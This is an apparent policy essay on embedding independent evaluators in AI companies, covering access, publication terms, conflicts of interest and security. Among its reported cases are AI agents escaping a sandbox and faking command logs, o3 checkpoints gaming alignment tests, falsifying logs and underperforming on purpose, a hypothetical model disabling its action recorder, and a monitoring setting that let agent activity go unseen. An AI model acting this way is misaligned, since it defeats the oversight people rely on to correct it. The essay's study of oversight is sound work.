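It is hard for evaluators to know what to ask for. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators on site are more likely to notice omissions, because they can compare a document with what they see in practice and ask the people who built the system follow-up questions. A company could build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to check that it matched the original, and it would soon be out of date.

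Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee. They prefer evaluators to work in the company's offices, partly because the company can better protect its secrets there. Their case for inside access is therefore stronger than their case for working on site.

Some direct evidence suggests that embedding evaluators works. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. No remote team tried the same thing, so it is hard to say how much being inside helped.

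### Six days at OpenAI

After the break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigate the agents' behaviour on site. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because they needed to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. They also asked for a more complete set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

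The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At ten seconds per entry, one person would need more than 3,000 hours to read the message board alone. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits.

About 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records because some environments had reset and some runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to fake the record of their commands, so a transcript could show one command when the agent had run another. The investigators found such techniques in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

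An investigator would want data from the machines an agent ran on to find out what it did in those cases, but OpenAI didn't give the team direct access to that data. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved, so they couldn't change its instructions and see whether it would attack again. They did learn that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

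Working in OpenAI's offices made it easier for the evaluators to ask questions, but it didn't make up for not having the model and data. An earlier agreement might have helped more. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who are already embedded when something goes wrong will know the company's systems and have contracts in place. Evaluators already at OpenAI could also have negotiated access to the model before the company had an embarrassing incident to worry about.

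### What a training run can reveal

By default, OpenAI in 2025 gave outside testers the models it meant to release. But a released model is the last of many versions, and earlier checkpoints can behave very differently.

The best public example is OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which traced o3's behaviour through part of its training. During reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training, o3 increasingly wrote in its reasoning that it might be facing a test of its alignment. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, even though OpenAI wasn't training the model on such tests. It stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests, so o3 hadn't started raising the possibility everywhere.

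*Metagaming* is a broader category that includes any reasoning about how somebody might grade or oversee the model, beyond what the scenario mentions. OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from this stage with the o3 it released:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to meet a required limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
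| Underperforming to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |

An evaluator who ran the log test 1,000 times would see about seven false logs on the released model and about 950 on the earlier checkpoint. If she had only the released model, she might reasonably stop worrying. The later training may have taught o3 to be honest, or it may have taught o3 to behave well when it expects to be checked and to stop writing down that expectation. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which explanation is right. The checkpoints don't settle this either, but an evaluator needs them to know that the question exists.

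Checkpoints also help evaluators interpret a model's reasoning. During training, o3 came to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading or overseeing it. The researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review. An evaluator who saw only the final version could easily mistake "scoreboard" for part of the scenario.

Training records can show what caused a problem. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what the grader likes, which makes the reasoning less useful to anyone monitoring it. Such an error would be very hard to discover from the model's answers. Anthropic has also said that its checks didn't catch every problematic training environment in time.

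An outside evaluator could check the training environments without reading all of them. If 1% of them reward cheating and she draws 200 at random, the chance that her sample includes at least one bad environment is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. She has to recognise the flaw when she sees it, and she has to choose the sample herself, because the company could otherwise leave out environments it doesn't want her to see.

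Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders assess training runs as they happen. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators in early pilots could supply tests for the company to run on its own checkpoints. Later, evaluators would inspect the training more directly. For example, if scheming became more common between two checkpoints, they would look at the data and environments the company had used in between.

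The proposal is less burdensome than it sounds. A company can give evaluators access to checkpoints through the same kind of interface it uses for a finished model, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying a release. A small sample of training environments is also much less useful to a competitor than the whole collection. The first stage is the weakest, because the company runs the tests itself and could make mistakes or report only some of the results. It is still a reasonable way to start, as long as the evaluators can soon run the tests themselves.

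### The pledges of September 2026

Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an external team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Altman responded with his pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

"Employee-like access" can mean broad or very limited access, because most employees can't see everything themselves. Amodei's promise is easier to check than Altman's because he specified which employees he had in mind.

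In November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment led to calls for new regulation. But METR worked without the unreleased models, which a member of Anthropic's own risk team would presumably expect to use.

OpenAI began in September by publishing a description of what it wanted assessors to do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted several organisations to examine its *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence held up, whether staff had followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. The document covered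 training and internal deployment as well as public release, so OpenAI had accepted much of the argument for letting assessors look inside.

### OpenAI's four pilots

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Three of them test or study AI behaviour. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

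| Assessor | Subject | Team and time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | six people, four months | selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | not given | samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
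| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of scores | six weeks from early December | a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | monitoring and debugging training runs | not given | model internals |

These pilots go well beyond what OpenAI's testers received in 2025. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. The first and third would be almost impossible to check with access only to the finished model. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run it is studying, and will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also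 agreed in outline on a separate assessment of the monitors.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access later, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should give OpenAI some reason to grant requests. Both plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider deciding whether to believe OpenAI will probably learn more from the other three.

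### How far the pilots fall short

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. Apollo's team can talk freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

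This matters because an employee with a worry may not be on the list. She is also less likely to speak up if the assessor has to tell her employer first.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI has decent reasons for some limits, since Slack channels mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans. But it could open only the channels of the teams under assessment. The current limits are hard to reconcile with a promise of employee-like access.

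Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI described the pilots as meeting its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He took the omission as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge. He also reported that some former OpenAI safety researchers called the conditions unacceptable.

The recommendations of Charnock and colleagues are specific, which makes them a more useful standard than the word "employee". They call for continuous assessments, since a company may change its models, monitors and permissions soon after an evaluator leaves. Pilots of six weeks and four months don't meet that standard. In fairness to OpenAI, Charnock and colleagues accept shorter reviews where continuous ones aren't yet feasible, as long as companies repeat them regularly and add others after serious incidents. Transluce's planned follow-up is a step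 toward such repeated reviews.

They also want companies to grant evaluators' requests for relevant information unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to explain any refusal. Transluce's agreement reverses this default by letting OpenAI decide on each request. OpenAI does better on escalation. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that process fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version.

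The largest gap is in the pilots' coverage. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, whether its models are aligned, and the security controls and permissions that confine the agents. OpenAI's pilots deal mostly with alignment and partly with monitoring. None of the four focuses mainly on sandboxes and permissions, although the models reached Hugging Face through a hole in a sandbox. OpenAI may be reluctant to show outsiders such sensitive controls, and as far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of them. These controls would still be the obvious subject for a fifth pilot.

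### Who would do the work, and who would pay

Few organisations can do this kind of work. Apollo's pilot alone will take two years of one person's working time. A permanent team of six at each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would require only 24 people, but some of them would need the skills of a senior alignment researcher, and AI companies want to hire those people too. Evaluators who work inside one company also have less time to test other companies' models before release.

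Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators, and suggest standard contracts and shared methods to save time. That seems right over several years, but it doesn't help much in 2027. Until the supply grows, it probably makes sense to use remote testing for questions that evaluators can answer through an interface, such as how much information about viruses a model can provide, and to send evaluators into the company for the rest.

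The host also has to spend money and staff time on vetting evaluators, supervising them and explaining its systems, though a company already does much of this for every new employee. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so an embedded team might well pay for itself if it prevented even one such incident every few years.

A company that volunteers also runs the risk that its evaluators will discover something embarrassing and a court will later order them to hand over their records. A competitor that lets nobody in has no such findings to worry about. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies will largely have to accept this risk, because an assessment that couldn't turn up anything bad wouldn't reassure anybody. That is a good answer for companies that want public trust, but it gives companies that don't care about trust no reason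 to take part.

### Getting too close to the host

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to like their hosts, depend on them for future work or hope for a job there. Banking supervisors have the same problem. In the US, some senior bank examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised until a year after they leave their agency. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, along with disclosure of conflicts and regular rotation of staff. With rotation, each new person has to learn the company's systems from scratch. If there aren't enough people to rotate, colleagues based elsewhere could review the findings.

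OpenAI's agreements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. The financial temptations can still be large. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, but most evaluators will never be able to show their independence by turning down so much money.

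Working closely with evaluators may also lead employees to watch what they say, or to move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't read. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors use, would help with some of this. They are harder to arrange at an AI company, which may need time to prepare secure devices and access. A permanent team needs them less because it also sees the company on ordinary days.

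### When full access isn't enough

The most worrying objection is that evaluators could get everything they ask for and still miss the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", to pursue rewards. In a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the model was strongly inclined to take part. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, even though Anthropic had the weights and training records and had created the fault itself.

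This was one model with a planted fault, and other methods might have caught it. The failure was in the tests, which is a reason to care about what outsiders do with their access, not to deny it. An embedded team that only reran Anthropic's automated tests would have reported the same reassuring result, and its independence would have made that result more credible. METR's freedom to design its own experiments at OpenAI is therefore valuable, and it makes sense for Transluce to ask whether OpenAI's tests detect what they are meant to. A company could make that question much easier to answer by training a few models like Hacker-Opus and letting the evaluators count how many its tests catch.

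## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Suppose an embedded team runs a company's alignment tests on ten deliberately misaligned models, and the tests catch only two. The company now knows its tests are weak, but whether anyone else finds out depends on the contract the evaluators signed before they started.

Public oversight needs somebody who can both see the evidence and freely report it. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can publish what they find, but they can't read Moonshot's training records or question its staff. METR saw a lot of private evidence at Anthropic in autumn 2026 but had to leave out most of the best evidence. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did these tests under non-disclosure agreements and didn't regard them as meaningful oversight.

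### Four sets of terms

Evaluators have gained a good deal of freedom since then, though not evenly. These are the terms of four arrangements, as the parties have described them:

| | OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company block the whole report? | yes, by refusing written approval | no, but it could leave the project | no | no |
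| What can it take out? | anything confidential | any non-public information about itself | any non-public information | it can ask for cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can evaluators publish results on unreleased models? | only with written permission | yes, after redactions | yes, after redactions | no |
| Can they say that something is missing? | not stated | yes | yes, and whether their findings depended on it | yes, if it affected their conclusions |
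| Does a board committee get the full version? | not stated | not stated | not stated | yes |

The first column comes from contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. Testers could use their results for non-commercial research, but they had to submit every publication to OpenAI first. Anything they discovered by using a non-public model was confidential, and so were the terms of the contract. The definition of a non-public model covered individual versions and snapshots, so a tester who found a fault in an early checkpoint couldn't assume that she could publish it once OpenAI launched the finished model.

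OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its treatment of METR's GPT-5 report is fairly reassuring. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was removed: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and the details and exact wording of the "assurance checklist" OpenAI had answered. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

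The checklist is still a loss because it worked as a kind of attestation, in which a company formally vouches for facts that an evaluator can't check herself, such as what its staff know about how they trained a model. A company can easily disown an employee's interview remark later, but a signed statement can embarrass the company if it turns out to be false. Attestation works much less well when outsiders can't read the statement.

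The bigger problem with a right of approval is that some reports may never be published. If evaluators wrote ten reports, three of them damning, and companies blocked two of those three, only one of the eight reports the public saw would be damning. It also matters who approves the reports, since a lawyer can check them for secrets but a communications team's job is to protect the company's reputation. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

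For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR got Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give up this right. They received a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. In return, METR let any company leave for any reason, without a public announcement, until that company had approved the use of some of its private information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and left. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

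METR's later terms with Anthropic are better for readers. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the six METR evaluators in Anthropic's offices could publish their conclusions without a veto. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

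METR's right to say what was missing proved valuable in November, when METR opened its assessment of Anthropic's research by stating how much Anthropic had redacted and listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without this, readers might have assumed they were seeing the whole basis for METR's conclusions. Some redactions, though, were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

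An evaluator who has read the full text of a company's document can also tell readers about its redactions. METR had the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions made for the public version.

Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's alignment tests, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A rule like this would be even more damaging in Apollo Research's pilot, because one of the claims Apollo is examining is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and some of those models may never be released to customers.

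### A fault in an unreleased model

Suppose an evaluator is studying a model that only the company's employees use and that writes much of the company's code. She finds that in 3% of long tasks, the model switches off the program that records its actions. Her contract heavily influences what the public, the board and a regulator learn about this.

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the evaluator would need the company's written permission to tell the public anything about the fault. Even if the company released a corrected version, she would need permission to report that it had solved the problem, because the faulty version would still be non-public. The directors would hear about the fault only if somebody in the company told them, and she couldn't volunteer the finding to a regulator. One of the excerpts allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator has to try to limit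 them and let the company take part in the proceedings. It also ends confidentiality for ordinary information after two years, by which time the model would be long obsolete, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets.

Under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR would first describe the fault to the company in a private report. The company could then approve a public description, perhaps without its name attached, or remove the details, in which case METR would note the gap if it thought the finding important enough. The company could also withdraw, and the public wouldn't know it had taken part. METR described no separate report for boards or regulators, so directors would depend on their own executives for information, and officials would read the same public report as everyone else.

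At Anthropic, METR could publish its conclusion that the risk was higher than the company had claimed. Anthropic could remove the 3% figure, the kind of task and probably the nature of the fault, since all of these are non-public information. METR could then say that its conclusion depended on something it wasn't allowed to describe, so the public would get a warning without knowing what it was about.

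In November, after METR's assessment appeared, a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the redacted information, and Anthropic refused. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, told the committee on 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

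Transluce's terms produce almost the opposite result. The public would learn nothing about the fault, though if OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected Transluce's conclusions, Transluce could say so. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive everything, including the 3%. This is an advantage because the committee, which oversees the company, wouldn't have to rely on executives to pass on bad news. But Transluce has announced no right to take the finding to a regulator if the committee does nothing. Its best option would be to look for the same fault in a model that OpenAI has released, because it could publish that result.

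Anthropic's terms are therefore better for the public, while Transluce's are better for the board. A company could easily offer both by letting evaluators publish their conclusions and say what is missing, and by sending the full report to a board committee and a government body that can keep it confidential.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest of these terms to defend. A company has a decent reason to hide an unreleased model's abilities from competitors, but OpenAI can already ask for such details to be cut. The ban also covers results of no use to competitors, such as a finding that a model interferes with its own monitoring. Much of the argument for letting evaluators into companies is that models can do harm before release. If OpenAI needs time to fix a fault, it could ask Transluce to wait for a fixed period before publishing.

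### Evidence as well as verdicts

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. This is sensible in principle, because telling the public whether a training method is dangerous shouldn't require revealing the method to competitors.

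Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish more than their conclusions. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' claims are also too vague to prove or disprove. Evaluators in this position are doing science more than checking compliance, so Cotra thinks they should publish their evidence as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult questions.

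Accountants broadly agree on how to count revenue, so they can approve a company's accounts without publishing every receipt, and it doesn't matter much which good accountant the company hired. Good alignment researchers, however, might disagree completely about the same transcripts.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which they struggle to do privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set safety standards. Finally, other experts could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly ones.

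METR's November assessment illustrates her point. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure what it showed as a whole. A third opinion would be most useful in such a case, but no outside expert can offer one without seeing the evidence.

Readers can do more with the parts that METR was able to publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis of Anthropic's capability scores. The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. A reader who finds one of these explanations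 more convincing can adjust her own estimate, but she can't do the same with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. In the report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

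Cotra and Anthropic disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly talking about different information. Cotra wants competitors to copy one another's methods for monitoring agents and training them to be honest, while Anthropic doesn't want competitors to copy its methods for making models more capable. A company could publish its monitoring and honesty methods and keep its capability methods secret. The two are hard to separate in an assessment of how fast a company's research is going, since rivals might learn how to speed up their own research from a full explanation of why the company's sped up. Anthropic's redactions are therefore easier to justify in that assessment than they would be in a report on whether its monitoring works.

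A better objection to Cotra's proposal is that companies may show evaluators less if they expect it to be published. METR offered companies a silent exit partly because it needed them to take part. If METR had insisted on full publication, the *Frontier Risk Report* might have covered one company, or none. I expect companies to hold back most about embarrassing incidents, which are also what the public most needs to hear about. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove much of the problem, but while participation is voluntary, evaluators have to give up some freedom to publish in exchange for access.

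Giving evaluators access does not ensure that their findings are useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that they are. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and staff time equal to two and a half full-time people. These figures suggest that METR was thorough, but they don't show whether its conclusions follow from what it saw. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, also said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator itself.

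Several companies' models broke out of their test environments in summer 2026. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting these incidents but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

### Pay, friendship and AEF-1

Evaluators may also hold back criticism because they depend on the company, most obviously for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften its findings.

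METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it would probably survive losing this one. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. With pooled funding, companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else would choose the evaluators, so evaluators wouldn't lose future work for writing a harsh report.

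An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and it says this affected both the design of the *Frontier Risk Report* and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

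Leaving out claims that can't be defended is good practice, as long as evaluators hold flattering claims to the same standard. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, because regulators and customers would very much like to know which of the four companies had the worst monitoring. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is about right when companies can withdraw whenever they like.

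*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

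Gyges is clearly right about authority, but METR's publications are some evidence against the argument about independence. METR said in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed one of its own warning thresholds, and in May it criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) published both its original review of that report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed. An evaluator that was merely protecting a friend would probably not have done this. It is harder to know what METR would do with a finding that could seriously damage Anthropic, because friendship would matter most in that case.

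Standard terms would help evaluators who worry about offending their hosts. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum operating conditions of evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the conditions behind different reports more easily. A minimum standard can also strengthen an evaluator's position in negotiations, because she can cite it when refusing a bad contract. This works only if other evaluators refuse too, since the company can otherwise hire someone less demanding.

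Even if Transluce fully describes the restriction on internal-only models, it may still be unable to publish what it found in one.

### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. A researcher whose job is to explain a company's systems to an evaluator handles sensitive information all day, and may disclose more than the company wanted while honestly trying to answer a question. Companies need to be able to discipline people who give away secrets. But if employees can't tell what they're allowed to share, the cautious ones will withhold even permitted information, and the evaluator won't know what they left out.

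A contract could make the line much clearer by listing the subjects that employees may discuss with evaluators, naming somebody who can settle doubtful cases within a day, and promising that nobody will lose their job for an honest answer on a listed subject. OpenAI has approved certain people to talk freely to Apollo. A list of subjects would also protect engineers who aren't among them.

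## Protecting secrets while granting deep access

A company that lets evaluators question its staff or use an unreleased model depends on the evaluators' security as well as its own. Evaluators are tempting targets because a small non-profit may have access to several companies' models but can spend far less on security than those companies do. METR had two security incidents in 2026 that give some idea of how a leak could happen.

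### METR's two incidents

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The largely AI-written app that controlled them had a flaw that silently switched off the login check, so for several days anyone on the internet could use it. An attacker got a METR key for AI models by asking an agent for it, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) suspects that the attacker was searching newly registered websites for such keys. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The AI developer had also given METR the credits for free, with no spending limit.

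The stolen key worked only for public models. METR keeps more sensitive material behind internal barriers, including keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning and anything it knows about training methods or release dates. The researcher had no access to this material, so the attacker got only what a paying customer could have bought.

The second incident came closer to a real leak. In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results. The database was meant to hold only data on non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw.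 The hackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or seen any private data.

METR has an interest in saying that nothing sensitive got out, though an outside security firm checked its findings on the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. These were ordinary mistakes, and evaluators with less money probably make more of them. Companies therefore have good reason to check an evaluator's security before granting access, but the mistakes are only weak evidence that deep access is too dangerous to grant.

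Hurel and colleagues recount a much worse leak in 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had given the researchers copies, whereas METR normally gets an account that the developer can close.

### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues rate seven kinds of access against eight risks in an *access-risk matrix*. The rating is high if an attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium if the access meaningfully helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

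An evaluator who can only query a model poses a medium risk of model theft, because she could use the answers for distillation. An evaluator who can read the model's internals poses a high risk, because she could copy the weights. Access to training data creates a high risk that somebody will work out how to build a similar model. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor.

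The ratings are only indicative, and one row combines reading the weights with reading the activations, which a company could easily separate. An evaluator who wants to train a lie detector on a model's activations doesn't need a copy of the weights. The high rating for theft is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold the weights file from her than to withhold the activations.

### Protections on site

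A company has the most control over evaluators who work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections, all of which have gaps:

| Protection | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed devices | leaks from an evaluator's own laptop or server | photographs of the screen, unless evaluators hand in their phones |
| Read-only access | tampering with models and safeguards | misuse of what evaluators read |
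| Logged sessions | misuse that goes unnoticed for weeks | misuse that looks like normal work |
| Screening of notes | code and technical details leaving the building | anything evaluators remember |
| Vetting | access for people with known ties to a competitor or hostile government | people whom somebody bribes later |
| Cooling-off periods | evaluators taking fresh secrets to a new job at a competitor | private conversations with the competitor's staff |

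Company devices would probably have prevented a theft like the one in March, which depended on a key that a researcher had put on a personal server.

Some of these protections also make evaluators less effective. When METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring, it found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel AI agents' activity, so the monitors skipped it. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with read-only access might have suspected the problem but couldn't have tested it. Companies could make read-only access the default and allow changes for agreed tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' traffic so that staff can tell a test from a real attack.

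Screening also threatens the evaluators' independence, because a company that reads every note before it leaves could censor material the evaluators need for their report. A neutral lawyer could hold the notes instead.

Bank and nuclear inspectors work under similar rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives the inspectors a lockable room, their own workstations and read-only access to its systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" in facilities that a country has declared, and the country's officials may accompany them. A country can also refuse a particular inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

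The nuclear rules suit inspectors who know in advance what they need to measure, which AI evaluators often don't. If OpenAI had drawn up a list of strategic points before July 2026, it might well have left out the package server through which its models escaped. AI companies would do better to copy the bank inspectors' locked room than to restrict evaluators to a fixed list of points.

American patent lawsuits may offer an even better comparison, because the person reading the secrets often works for a competitor. Under one federal court's rules, the other side reads source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. Nobody may take copies away, and the lawyers log every inspection. If that is safe enough for a rival's expert, it should be safe enough for a non-profit that builds no models.

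### Tests that the developer runs

Evaluators can avoid handling secrets by writing a test and having the developer run it. They see only the results, so a hacker who breaks into an evaluator's computer won't find any keys or a copy of the model.

But the developer then sees her questions, which might end up in the training data for its next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer could even train a model to underperform on just those questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that evaluators need secrecy as much as developers do.

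### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Trask and colleagues explain how a developer and an evaluator can use one without showing each other their secrets:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
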